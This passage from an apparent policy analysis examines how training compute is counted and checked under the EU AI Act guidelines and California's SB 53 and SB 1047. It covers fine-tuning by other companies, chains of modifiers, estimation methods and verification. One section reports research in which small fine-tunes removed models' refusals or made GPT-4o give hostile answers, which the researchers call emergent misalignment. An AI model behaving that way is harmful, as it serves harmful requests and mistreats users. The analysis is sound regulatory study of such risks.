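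For ten models with no shared training, the study's two rules differ by a factor of ten. Erben and colleagues are also stricter when the parts of a merged model handle different kinds of data. For example, they add the training compute of a language model to that of a separately trained image model. It isn't obvious why they should add compute in this case but not for ten language experts.

Joint training adds more compute. If each token uses two experts of 100 billion parameters each, and the developer freezes the experts and trains only the router, the frozen weights still take 4 FLOP per parameter per token, so training on 100 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. With this included, the combined model is above the European threshold under either rule, but it is above California's threshold of 10^26 only if all the compute is added together.

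The choice of rule has more effect in Europe when the component models are smaller. If a developer combines ten separate models of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each, the result counts as 2 × 10^25 under the Commission's rule and 2 × 10^24 under the study's, before any joint training. Erben and colleagues concede that a developer could exploit their rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. For example, one expert of 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP and nine of 9 × 10^24 would count as 9.9 × 10^24 after the joint training above, although the training would actually use 9.1 × 10^25. The researchers had seen no evidence that developers were doing this and would reconsider if it happened.

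Neither rule accounts for what the component models have learned. Ten models trained on much the same web text learn mostly the same things, so adding their compute overstates the combined model's capability. Combining models adds more when they were trained on different data. A regulator could test this by measuring the loss of real combined models. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP should have about 11% lower loss than one trained with 10^25, so the combined model's loss would show which of the two it resembles.

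### The records a count would need

Erben and colleagues propose that developers keep records of the cluster specifications for each training phase, the chips' utilisation, the duration, the model's architecture and the estimation method. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty in their estimates. Neither list includes a record of which earlier weights each set of weights came from, and without that record nobody can tell whether a training run contributed to the released model.

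A usable log would record each run's starting checkpoint, its active parameters and tokens (or chips and hours), and any later run or merge that used its weights. A developer could then add up all the training that led to the released model without counting any of it twice. To claim the EU exclusion for experiments, the developer would also need to record who or what chose between the runs, and on what evidence.

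A count of all compute used in development has to include crashed runs and small trials, and record which project each one served. Hugging Face's tally of chips and days is enough to calculate that total, but it doesn't link the released weights to particular checkpoints. Developers would have to record those links during training, because they may delete old checkpoints to free storage long before a regulator asks about them.

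## Fine-tuning of open-weight models by other companies

When a company downloads an open-weight model and trains it further, the compute behind the resulting weights comes from two companies. Regulators have to decide whether the company doing the further training takes on a developer's duties, and whether the original developer's compute counts toward the new model's total.

The European Commission calls a company that fine-tunes another company's model a downstream modifier. It treats the modifier as the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission thinks few modifications reach this level today and describes the rule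 as mainly forward-looking.

The rule covers only companies that act independently of the original developer. The developer's own updates count as work on the same model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online interface, it can be unclear which of them modified it. The Commission would decide such cases individually, partly by looking at who controls the weights.

### A third of the original's compute

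The Commission made the limit relative because the same training data takes more compute to process on a larger model. If a modifier trains all N parameters on D_M tokens, and the original developer trained them on D tokens, then

modification / original training = (6 × N × D_M) / (6 × N × D) = D_M / D

For ordinary fine-tuning, the compute limit effectively limits the amount of training data. The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples was trained on 12 trillion tokens, so a modifier becomes its provider after training it on more than 4 trillion tokens (2.4 × 10^24 FLOP).

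The one-third threshold treats models of different sizes equally, but not models trained on different amounts of text. The Commission's examples include a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and one with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion. A modifier reaches the threshold after training the first model on 1.1 trillion tokens or the second on 12 trillion.

Compute also depends on the fine-tuning method. Many modifiers use low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This avoids computing nearly all the weight gradients, reducing compute from 6 to about 4 FLOP per parameter per token. With this method, a modifier of the 100-billion-parameter model would reach the one-third threshold only after training on about 6 trillion tokens.

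With reinforcement learning, the result can depend on which of the Commission's two definitions of training compute applies. In the earlier example, where a quarter of the 10 trillion tokens of rollouts were used, the weight updates took 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 21% of the original model's compute. Including the compute used to generate all the rollouts brings the total to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 49%. The Commission uses the narrow definition for models without systemic risk, so the modifier could argue that the 21% figure applies.

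### When the original figure is unknown

If a modifier can't be expected to know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces that figure with a legal threshold. The limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it isn't.

| Original model | Its training compute (FLOP) | Limit if the modifier knows this | Limit if it doesn't |
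|---|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| With systemic risk | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Without systemic risk | 9 × 10^24 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Without systemic risk | 2 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

A company that adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP to the first model in the table becomes a provider only if it doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original. For the third model, the limits for known and unknown original compute differ by a factor of 90.

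The fallback sensibly prevents a modifier from escaping the duties by claiming ignorance, but the modifier bears the consequences of the original developer's secrecy. The modifier may also be unsure which fallback applies, because whether a model has systemic risk usually depends on the missing compute figure.

Companies that modify open-weight models can often avoid the fallback threshold. They can count the parameters from the weights, so they need only the number of training tokens to estimate the original model's training compute within the Commission's 30% margin.

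### The April 2025 draft and the case it covered

The EU AI Office's draft set fixed compute limits for modifiers. A modifier became a provider if it used more than 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the draft's threshold for general-purpose models. It took on the systemic-risk duties if it used more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model that already had systemic risk. These limits didn't depend on what the modifier knew, but they were stricter for large models. For a model originally trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the second limit is only 6% of the original compute.

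The draft also made the modifier take on the systemic-risk duties if the original model was below the systemic-risk threshold but its compute and the modifier's together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. This applied only if the modifier knew the original model's compute or could reasonably be expected to. The EU AI Office reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the model for systemic risk. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, support this rule because it stops companies from avoiding the duties by dividing the work among themselves.

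The Commission's draft added the original developer's compute to the modifier's, but the final section on modifiers dropped this rule. Suppose a developer trains an open model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold, so the draft would have covered the second company. Under the final text, the company does not count as a provider under the one-third test, because its modification used only 22% as much compute as the original training. The original developer's model is also still below the threshold.

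The final text's annex on counting includes the compute used to produce any weights a model starts from. The modified model's cumulative total is therefore 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities under Article 51. But the duty to notify the Commission falls on a model's provider, and under the one-third test this model has no provider.

The Commission could still argue that the company is a provider. The one-third figure is only indicative, and a modification that takes a model over the threshold arguably changes its systemic risk significantly. That reading fits the purpose of the Act better, but a company that relied on the published figure would have a reasonable defence.

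For a single modifier, this gap is narrow. If O is the original model's compute and M the modifier's, the gap requires O + M to exceed 10^25 while M is no more than O / 3, which is possible only if O is above 7.5 × 10^24. If the original used 6 × 10^24, for example, a modifier would have to use more than 4 × 10^24, or more than two-thirds of the original's compute, to pass the threshold. The modifier would then clearly be a provider, and under the annex it would have to count the original's compute as well.

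A company that can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model becomes a provider if its modification uses more than 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If it uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP, it is therefore a provider, but it can't calculate the total compute that would show whether its model has systemic risk.

### Chains of modifiers

Several companies often modify the same open-weight model, one after another. Suppose the first model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each company in the chain adds 30%, just under the limit. The Commission doesn't explain what "original model" means after the first modification. It could be the model from the first large pre-training run or the model that each company downloaded.

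| Total compute after | If each adds 30% of the first model's compute | If each adds 30% of the compute behind the model it downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| One modifier | 7.8 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Two modifiers | 9.6 × 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^25 |
| Three modifiers | 1.14 × 10^25 | 1.32 × 10^25 |
| Ten modifiers | 2.4 × 10^25 | 8.3 × 10^25 |

Total compute passes the European threshold at the second or third modifier, but no single modifier uses more than the one-third limit. After ten modifiers, at least three-quarters of the compute used to produce the weights comes from companies that the test doesn't treat as providers.

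A regulator could instead add up all the changes since the last version that had a provider. By the second modification, the changes would total at least 60% of the original compute, so the second modifier would become the provider. This approach would make a company answer for training it didn't do and would require reliable records from everyone earlier in the chain, but it would prevent a long chain of modifications from escaping the test altogether. The Commission's wording doesn't require it, since it compares the original with "the modification", in the singular.

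A company that splits its own work into several rounds has a weaker case for counting each round separately, because applying the Commission's lifecycle rule to a modifier would mean adding its rounds together. Once a modifier becomes a provider, it makes sense to treat its model as the original for the next company, which also raises that company's limit.

### Who is responsible afterwards

Below the limit, the original developer remains responsible for the model it released, and a company that modifies it has no duties as a model provider. That company may still have duties under other parts of the AI Act, for instance if it builds the model into a recruitment tool.

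A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a model without systemic risk must document its modification, but not the original developer's work. It must also adopt a copyright policy for the data it used and publish a summary of that data. If it is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative there. A company that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the data summary.

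If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier then takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification. The April draft required a new risk assessment of the whole modified model. The final text lacks that sentence, but a modifier could hardly assess systemic risk by looking only at its own changes.

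A company can also become the provider without training anything. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the Commission treats whoever builds the model into a product sold there as the model's provider. Hacker and Holweg would extend the provider's duties to any company that puts its own name on someone else's model, by analogy with the Act's rule for high-risk systems.

A company that modifies a model may know little about its training data or the risks the original developer found. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose that the original developer test the base model in general use and the modifier test its version in the intended setting. If someone keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can run both versions on the same prompts to see whether a harmful answer comes from the original or from the modification.

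### California's two approaches

California's SB 53 has no one-third rule. Its cumulative total includes the compute used for later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25, the total on the natural reading is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

It is less clear whether the second company has any duties. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that contributed only 2 × 10^25 operations can argue that it has not used that much. But the law counts the original training run toward the total, and it does not require the same company to have done both runs. California may therefore have the same gap as the EU, in which the combined training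 produces a frontier model but neither company is clearly responsible for it.

California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. If the original model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, the fine-tuning threshold would have been 6% of that compute, far below the one-third share that the European Commission now uses.

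The clause applied only to models the bill already covered, so it would not have settled the case of 9 × 10^25 plus 2 × 10^25. For fine-tuning below the threshold, SB 1047 left more responsibility with the original developer, whose safety tests had to address the possibility that others would modify the model in harmful ways.

### Products built on open weights

Cursor's Composer 2.5 is well above the one-third limit if Handy AI is right that 85% of the model's compute came from Cursor. That estimate would mean Cursor used 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot used to train the original model, Kimi K2.5. Even if only a tenth of Cursor's compute went to weight updates, that tenth would equal 57% of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5.

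Composer 2.5 probably also exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the basis for K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters, which takes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If K2.5 took at least that much, Cursor added at least 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the 10^25 threshold even without Moonshot's compute, so the gap in the Commission's text doesn't affect the result. Offering a model inside an application counts as placing it on the market, so Cursor can't avoid the duties by withholding the weights.

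Most modifications are much smaller. In 2025, Nvidia turned Meta's Llama 3.1 405B into a reasoning model, Llama-Nemotron Ultra. It cut the model to 253 billion parameters, trained it on 65 billion tokens with the original as its teacher, and continued with another 88 billion tokens. These two stages took about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, including the teacher's forward passes, which is less than 1% of what Meta used to train the original. Nvidia then used about 140,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning, which brings the total to a few per cent of Meta's compute at most, far below a third.

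### Whether small modifications matter

The one-third limit works well only if smaller modifications rarely change a model significantly, and the evidence on safety is against this. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with many requests it had been trained to refuse. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The strongest of these models, GPT-4o, began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they named emergent misalignment.

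Even at 1,000 tokens each, 6,000 examples come to only 6 million tokens, or one two-millionth of the 100-billion-parameter model's original training data. Any compute limit low enough to cover such a modification would also cover harmless ones by almost everyone who fine-tunes a model.

Large gains in capability usually take more compute than that, but they can still take far less than a third, as with OpenAI's o1. A modifier with a good method could get similar gains from an open-weight model and remain outside the rules.

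Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute limit and add a second test, called consequence scanning. Whoever modifies a model would consider in advance what could go wrong, and would become a provider if they found major risks, however little compute they had used. Fine-tuning on ordinary industrial data would normally pass, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. Hacker and Holweg rejected a purely risk-based rule because it would require full testing after every change, which they considered too burdensome for small companies.

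Their test would catch a company that trains a model on obviously dangerous material. It is less suited to emergent misalignment, the problem they cite against a pure compute limit, because nobody looking at a dataset of insecure code would have expected it to make a model hostile in conversation. Finding such effects requires testing the finished model.

### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

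Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose measuring the change directly. Their study is a companion to that of Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre. They would test the original and the modified model in four cognitive domains, give each model a capability level in each domain, and add up the absolute differences:

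distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

where a and b are the levels of the two models. If the distance exceeds a set limit, the modified model counts as new.

This measure works well when companies modify a model in turn, because their changes add up if they affect different domains or go in the same direction. Suppose the limit is 0.8, one company raises a model's level in one domain by 0.4, and the next raises another domain by 0.6. Neither step exceeds the limit, but the distance from the original model to the final one is 1.0. If the second company had instead undone the first one's change, the distance would be zero, but the total compute would still include both changes. A regulator would have to decide which earlier model to use for the comparison.

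Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider comparing models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. This method uses the probability each model gives to every option, and corrects for how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree by chance. A score of 1 means the models always make the same choice with full confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The method can detect narrow changes, but the result depends heavily on which questions the regulator picks. For general-purpose models, Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability levels because these reflect broad changes.

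Capability levels have a serious weakness as a safety test. Removing a model's refusals may leave its knowledge and reasoning unchanged, so the distance between the capability levels of the original and modified models could be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of tendencies, but leave this to later work. They also set no limit for either measure, because they regard setting one as a policy decision.

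Testing every modified model would be costly, so possible alternatives include cheaper signs of change, such as compute, money spent, and the amount and variety of data. Compute has clear limits as a sign of change. Adding a skill is much harder than removing one, so the same number of operations can have very different effects. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits, can change a model's behaviour without any training.

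To test whether compute is a good enough indicator, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose applying one method, such as low-rank adaptation, in varying amounts to several models and measuring how much each model's capability levels change. A regulator would set a compute limit only if compute predicted those changes, and the limit could differ by method. The European Commission (2025) says the research programme behind the study informed its guidelines. But the Commission cites no such experiments for the one-third limit, only an expectation that a modification of that size will change a model significantly.

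## How developers estimate their own figure and how it can be checked

Whatever a law counts as training compute, the developer has to calculate the total, and the result is always approximate. The European Commission lets developers use any method and describes two, one that starts from the chips and one that starts from the model.

### The two methods

The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

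compute = units × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

The units are the chips, and the peak speed is the most operations per second a chip can theoretically perform. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

The architecture-based method counts the work the model requires:

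compute = passes × operations per pass

A pass here means a forward pass plus a backward pass. For a language model with N parameters trained on D tokens, one pass per token at 6 FLOP per parameter gives the 6 × N × D rule.

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model to try both methods. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The architecture-based method gives

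6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Pre-training took 2.664 million hours of chip time on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or about 54 days. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and the H100's peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed, the cluster would have performed

2,048 × 4.68 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

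At a utilisation of 35%, the hardware-based method also gives 3.3 × 10^24. The table shows how far other assumptions move the result.

| Method | Assumption | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 37 billion active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Architecture | All 671 billion parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Hardware | 16-bit peak speed, 35% utilisation | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Hardware | 16-bit peak speed, 50% utilisation | 4.7 × 10^24 |
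| Hardware | 8-bit peak speed, 50% utilisation | 9.5 × 10^24 |

Extending DeepSeek's model to longer texts and post-training it took another 124,000 chip-hours, which adds less than 5%. The company's figures leave out earlier research and trial runs.

### Active or total parameters

The correct way to estimate training compute for a sparse model such as DeepSeek-V3 is to count only the active parameters. This puts DeepSeek-V3 at a third of the European threshold, while counting all 671 billion parameters puts it at six times the threshold.

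The EU AI Office's April 2025 draft defined the model size in the formula as the parameters "active per forward pass". The Commission's final text instead uses the total number of parameters, but offers the formula only for "some dense" language models. A developer of a sparse model should therefore use the general method of counting the operations in each pass, which again leads to the active parameters. Applying the final text's formula to DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model, would overstate its compute 18-fold.

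Even when N counts only active parameters, the 6 × N rule is less accurate for sparse models than for dense ones. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the model's training compute at about 250 billion operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, while the rule gives 222 billion. Over the whole of pre-training, the paper's figure comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 13% more than the rule gives. For the dense Llama model with 405 billion parameters, the paper's figure is less than 1% above the rule's. One likely reason is attention. It takes as much arithmetic in a sparse model as in a dense one with layers of the same width, so it makes up a larger share of the sparse model's smaller total.

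The Commission also restricts the formula to large models, but its test for "large" appears to contain a mistake. A footnote says that the number of parameters should be well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Any model with a few hundred thousand parameters would pass that test, even with inputs of a million tokens. Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites, compared input length with the width of the model's layers rather than the number of parameters. DeepSeek-V3's layers are about 7,000 numbers wide, which is far more than a twelfth of its earlier input length of 4,096 tokens, but less than a twelfth of the 128,000 tokens to which DeepSeek later extended it. For training on inputs that long, a developer should count the computation for attention separately.

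A model may have more than one active parameter count. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists both 8 billion and 16 billion activated parameters for one model. An outsider who didn't know which figure applied to which training tokens could get the training compute wrong by a factor of two.

### What utilisation means

The Commission asks for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without defining it, and the term has at least three meanings. Monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip was doing any work. A chip can be busy 95% of the time while performing a third of the operations it could, so using this percentage would give a compute estimate nearly three times the true figure.

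Engineers usually prefer model FLOP utilisation, which compares the speed of training with the fastest speed the chips could theoretically achieve:

utilisation = (tokens per second × operations per token) / (units × peak speed)

Erben and colleagues use this measure of utilisation and say that language models typically reach 20 to 60%. But putting it into the hardware formula cancels the number of units and the peak speed, leaving tokens per second × seconds × operations per token, which is the architecture-based estimate again. A developer that calculates utilisation this way will therefore get two matching estimates even if its figure for operations per token is wrong.

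The third meaning is the number of operations the chips actually performed, as a share of their peak. This does give an independent estimate. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record floating-point operations, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

Developers and outsiders who have no measurement of hardware utilization have to assume a value. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples, which looks high. DeepSeek-V3's published figures imply 35%. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which also implies about 35% if the model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35% for pre-training.

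Estimates based on chip hours can go wrong. In one of its examples, the Commission multiplies 370,000 H100 hours by 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a language model with one billion parameters. By the 6 × N × D rule, that model would have had to train on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the Commission's list. More likely, the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or the hours included other work.

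### Number formats and recomputation

Developers can store the numbers in a calculation with 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving typically lets a chip perform twice as many operations per second. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues support this approach because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well whichever format is used.

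The number format still matters for the hardware-based method, which needs the right peak speed. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained partly in 8-bit arithmetic, for which a chip's peak speed is twice its 16-bit peak. A utilisation of 35% of the 16-bit peak is therefore 17.5% of the 8-bit peak, and a developer that multiplied the 8-bit peak by 35% would get twice the correct total. In its draft, the EU AI Office told developers to use a weighted average if the same chips worked in several formats. The final text keeps the weighted average for different types of chip but no longer mentions formats.

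Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the rule could fall to 0.16 for very low-precision models such as BitNet, which stores each weight as a single bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. This would reduce the 100-billion-parameter model's total from 7.2 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. But they get 0.16 by dividing 6 by the saving in energy, while a FLOP threshold is based on the number of operations. Removing every multiplication and keeping every addition would reduce the 6 only to 3.

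The methods also give different totals when activations are recomputed during training, which can add a third to the work. The architecture-based method and model FLOP utilisation automatically leave out the recomputation, as the Commission allows, but counters on the chips include it. If the counters record 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a training run that recomputed all activations, the figure to compare with the threshold is three-quarters of that, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

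The correction is harder when a developer recomputes only some activations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that lets engineers choose which individual results to recompute. The developer would then have to record those choices to know how much to subtract.

### The 30% margin

The Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a developer reports R, the true amount may be anywhere from 0.7 × R to 1.3 × R. The threshold falls inside that range whenever R is between

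10^25 / 1.3 ≈ 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25

If a reported figure falls in this band, the estimate can't establish whether the model is above or below the threshold. The April draft's 5% tolerance would have narrowed the band to between 9.5 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25. That tolerance was probably unrealistic, because the simple and detailed counts for DeepSeek-V3 already differ by 13%, before any uncertainty about synthetic data or reinforcement learning.

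DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, falls within the wider band. It has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which takes 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3% below the 10^25 threshold. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, and trained a single model to imitate them. Whether the total passes the threshold depends on how much compute these later stages took and which of them count.

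The margin doesn't entitle a developer to subtract 30% from its best estimate. If that estimate is slightly below the threshold, what the developer should do is less clear, because the Commission expects notification when a model is "reasonably likely" to cross but doesn't say how likely that is. Suppose the estimate is 9.5 × 10^24, the errors follow a bell curve, and the 30% margin covers 95% of them. The chance that the true total exceeds 10^25 is then about 36%. A cautious developer would notify, but one that didn't could reasonably argue that crossing was unlikely.

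### Averaging two estimates

Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates and would compare the average with the threshold. Across the 23 models they compared, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a twofold difference is not unusual.

The study averages the two estimates in two different ways. The main text uses the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The annex, which is meant as model guidance for developers, uses the harmonic mean, which is twice the product divided by the sum. The harmonic mean is only about 1% lower when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, but the gap widens as they move apart. For estimates of 7.5 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.02 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.8 × 10^24, below it.

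Averaging the two estimates makes sense if they measure the same thing with random errors, but often they measure different things. If the hardware figure is higher because it includes recomputation or a restarted run, the average still includes about half of that work, which the rules exclude. It would then be better to find the cause of the difference and correct the wrong estimate. Erben and colleagues also recommend investigating large differences, which is probably the more useful part of their proposal.

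The Commission didn't adopt the requirement. A developer may use one method throughout or choose whichever suits each part of the work. The architecture-based method can separate a training run into its parts, which matters when only some of them count. The hardware-based method reveals less about the model's design and automatically includes the compute used by unusual training techniques. However, it can't separate the compute used by two programs sharing a chip, or measure work done on someone else's chips, such as queries to another company's model.

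### When the estimate is due

The Commission wants developers to estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run begins. A developer that has to notify the Commission must give the amount to two significant figures and describe the method, including any approximations.

Erben and colleagues set out what a developer typically knows at each stage:

| Stage | Usual timing | What the developer knows |
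|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3–12 months before training | Approximate model size and the most compute available |
| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | Rough parameter count and amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A tested design and settings |
| Committing the chips | Up to 2 weeks before | The final configuration |
| End of training | 2–6 months after the start | The amount actually used |

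The study recommends notification when the developer commits the chips, which is at most two weeks before training in this table but three to four weeks before it in the study's summary. The right moment probably depends on how close the planned run is to the threshold. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP can be nearly certain, even while ordering chips, that it will cross the threshold, but one planning 1.1 × 10^25 may not know until its experiments are finished.

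The plan also determines which method gives the better forecast. If a developer has fixed the size of the model and the number of tokens, slower chips lengthen the run but don't change the total, so the architecture-based method is more reliable. If it has instead reserved 10,000 H100s for exactly 40 days, the total depends on utilisation. The run would use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 35% utilisation and 9.6 × 10^24 at 28%.

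Developers must be able to explain the figure afterwards. The AI Act requires them to document the assumptions and uncertainty behind the estimate, as well as training time and energy consumption, even for models below the threshold. Erben and colleagues would also have them document the number format, expected hardware failures, the shortest and longest planned duration, and a formula for each phase of training. They would accept averages rather than a log of every chip, because something fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips.

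### What developers publish

Few developers publish a compute total, and those that do often don't explain how they calculated it. DeepSeek is more open than most, since it reports active parameters, tokens and, for V3, chip-hours. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish much less about their leading models.

Epoch AI fills many of the gaps in its public database by applying the same two methods to whatever information is available. When a company publishes parameters and tokens, the estimate is simple. When only the cluster and the length of the run are known, utilisation becomes the main uncertainty. Suppose a company used 50,000 H100s for 60 days. At Epoch AI's assumed range of 15 to 35%, the run used between 3.8 × 10^25 and 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold of 10^26. At the Commission's 50%, it used 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

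If neither the model's size nor its hardware is public, analysts can infer from its benchmark scores how much compute such a model would normally need. This can show that a model is probably large, but it can't reliably show whether the model is above or below a threshold.

### What an outsider can check

A regulator can ask a developer for more information than a newspaper or research group could obtain. Erben and colleagues suggest first checking whether the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates agree, and treating a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. This check would catch only large errors. A developer whose model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP could report an honest hardware-based figure and an architecture-based figure of 9 × 10^24, and still pass because the two differ by less than a factor of six.

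The developer also supplies the inputs for both estimates. For DeepSeek-V3, anyone can download the weights and confirm the number of active parameters. The declared tokens and chip-hours then imply a utilisation of 35%, which is plausible and matches Llama 3.1 405B. The two declared figures are therefore consistent with each other, but a developer that wanted to understate its compute could have chosen both to be consistent.

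A third way to estimate training compute is from electricity use, which the regulator can compare with meter readings. But scientific simulations can draw as much power as AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes one for the other.

Cloud companies' billing records are better evidence because they don't come from the developer. They give an upper limit on the size of a training run. A provider that rented out 2,048 H800s for 54 days could say that the customer performed at most 9.5 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.9 × 10^25 in 8-bit. Only the 16-bit limit would show that the run was below the European threshold.

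A cloud provider could use software that distinguishes training from other work by its power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, such software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work, and it is less accurate when a developer splits a run among several providers. The provider's records are also less independent when the provider and the developer belong to the same company.

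European officials would have trouble obtaining these records. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand data from cloud providers. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily ask their providers for the data and submit it as proof.

The other check that Erben and colleagues propose is to investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, but such performance can't distinguish an efficient developer from a dishonest one. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B with about an eleventh of the chip time, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that some people doubted DeepSeek's figures. Yet by the 6 × N × D rule, V3 needed less than a tenth of Llama's operations, mainly because it uses so few of its parameters for each token. An investigation would have been justified, but it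 probably would have found no error in the arithmetic.

None of these checks would reveal a training run that a developer never declared. To find such runs, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, keeping a register of large clusters, and protecting employees who report violations. The AI Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to such reports.

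A meter on the chip would measure compute more directly. The counters in the H100 are a starting point, but Nvidia designed them to help debug software, and someone who controls the chip could tamper with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, which would then take another four years to become sufficiently widespread.

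## One model counted under each rule

A perfect meter would record every operation, but a regulator would still have to decide which ones to add up. To see how much depends on that decision, suppose a developer makes the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples with help from two other models. In units of 10^24 FLOP, the European threshold is 10 and California's is 100. The work is as follows:

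- Pre-training on 12 trillion tokens takes 7.2.
- In reinforcement learning, the model generates 5 trillion tokens of rollouts, which takes 1.0, and trains on 2 trillion of them, which takes 1.2.
- Another company's open-weight model, with 400 billion parameters, writes 1.25 trillion tokens of training text on the developer's chips. This takes 1.0.
- The developer's own 500-billion-parameter teacher, which took 60 to train, supplies soft labels for 2 trillion tokens. This takes 2.0.
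- Abandoned runs take 4.0. The engineers learn from them but reuse no weights or data.

| Computation | Weight updates only | EU guidelines, text kept private | EU guidelines, text published | Erben and colleagues' test | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning: rollouts | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
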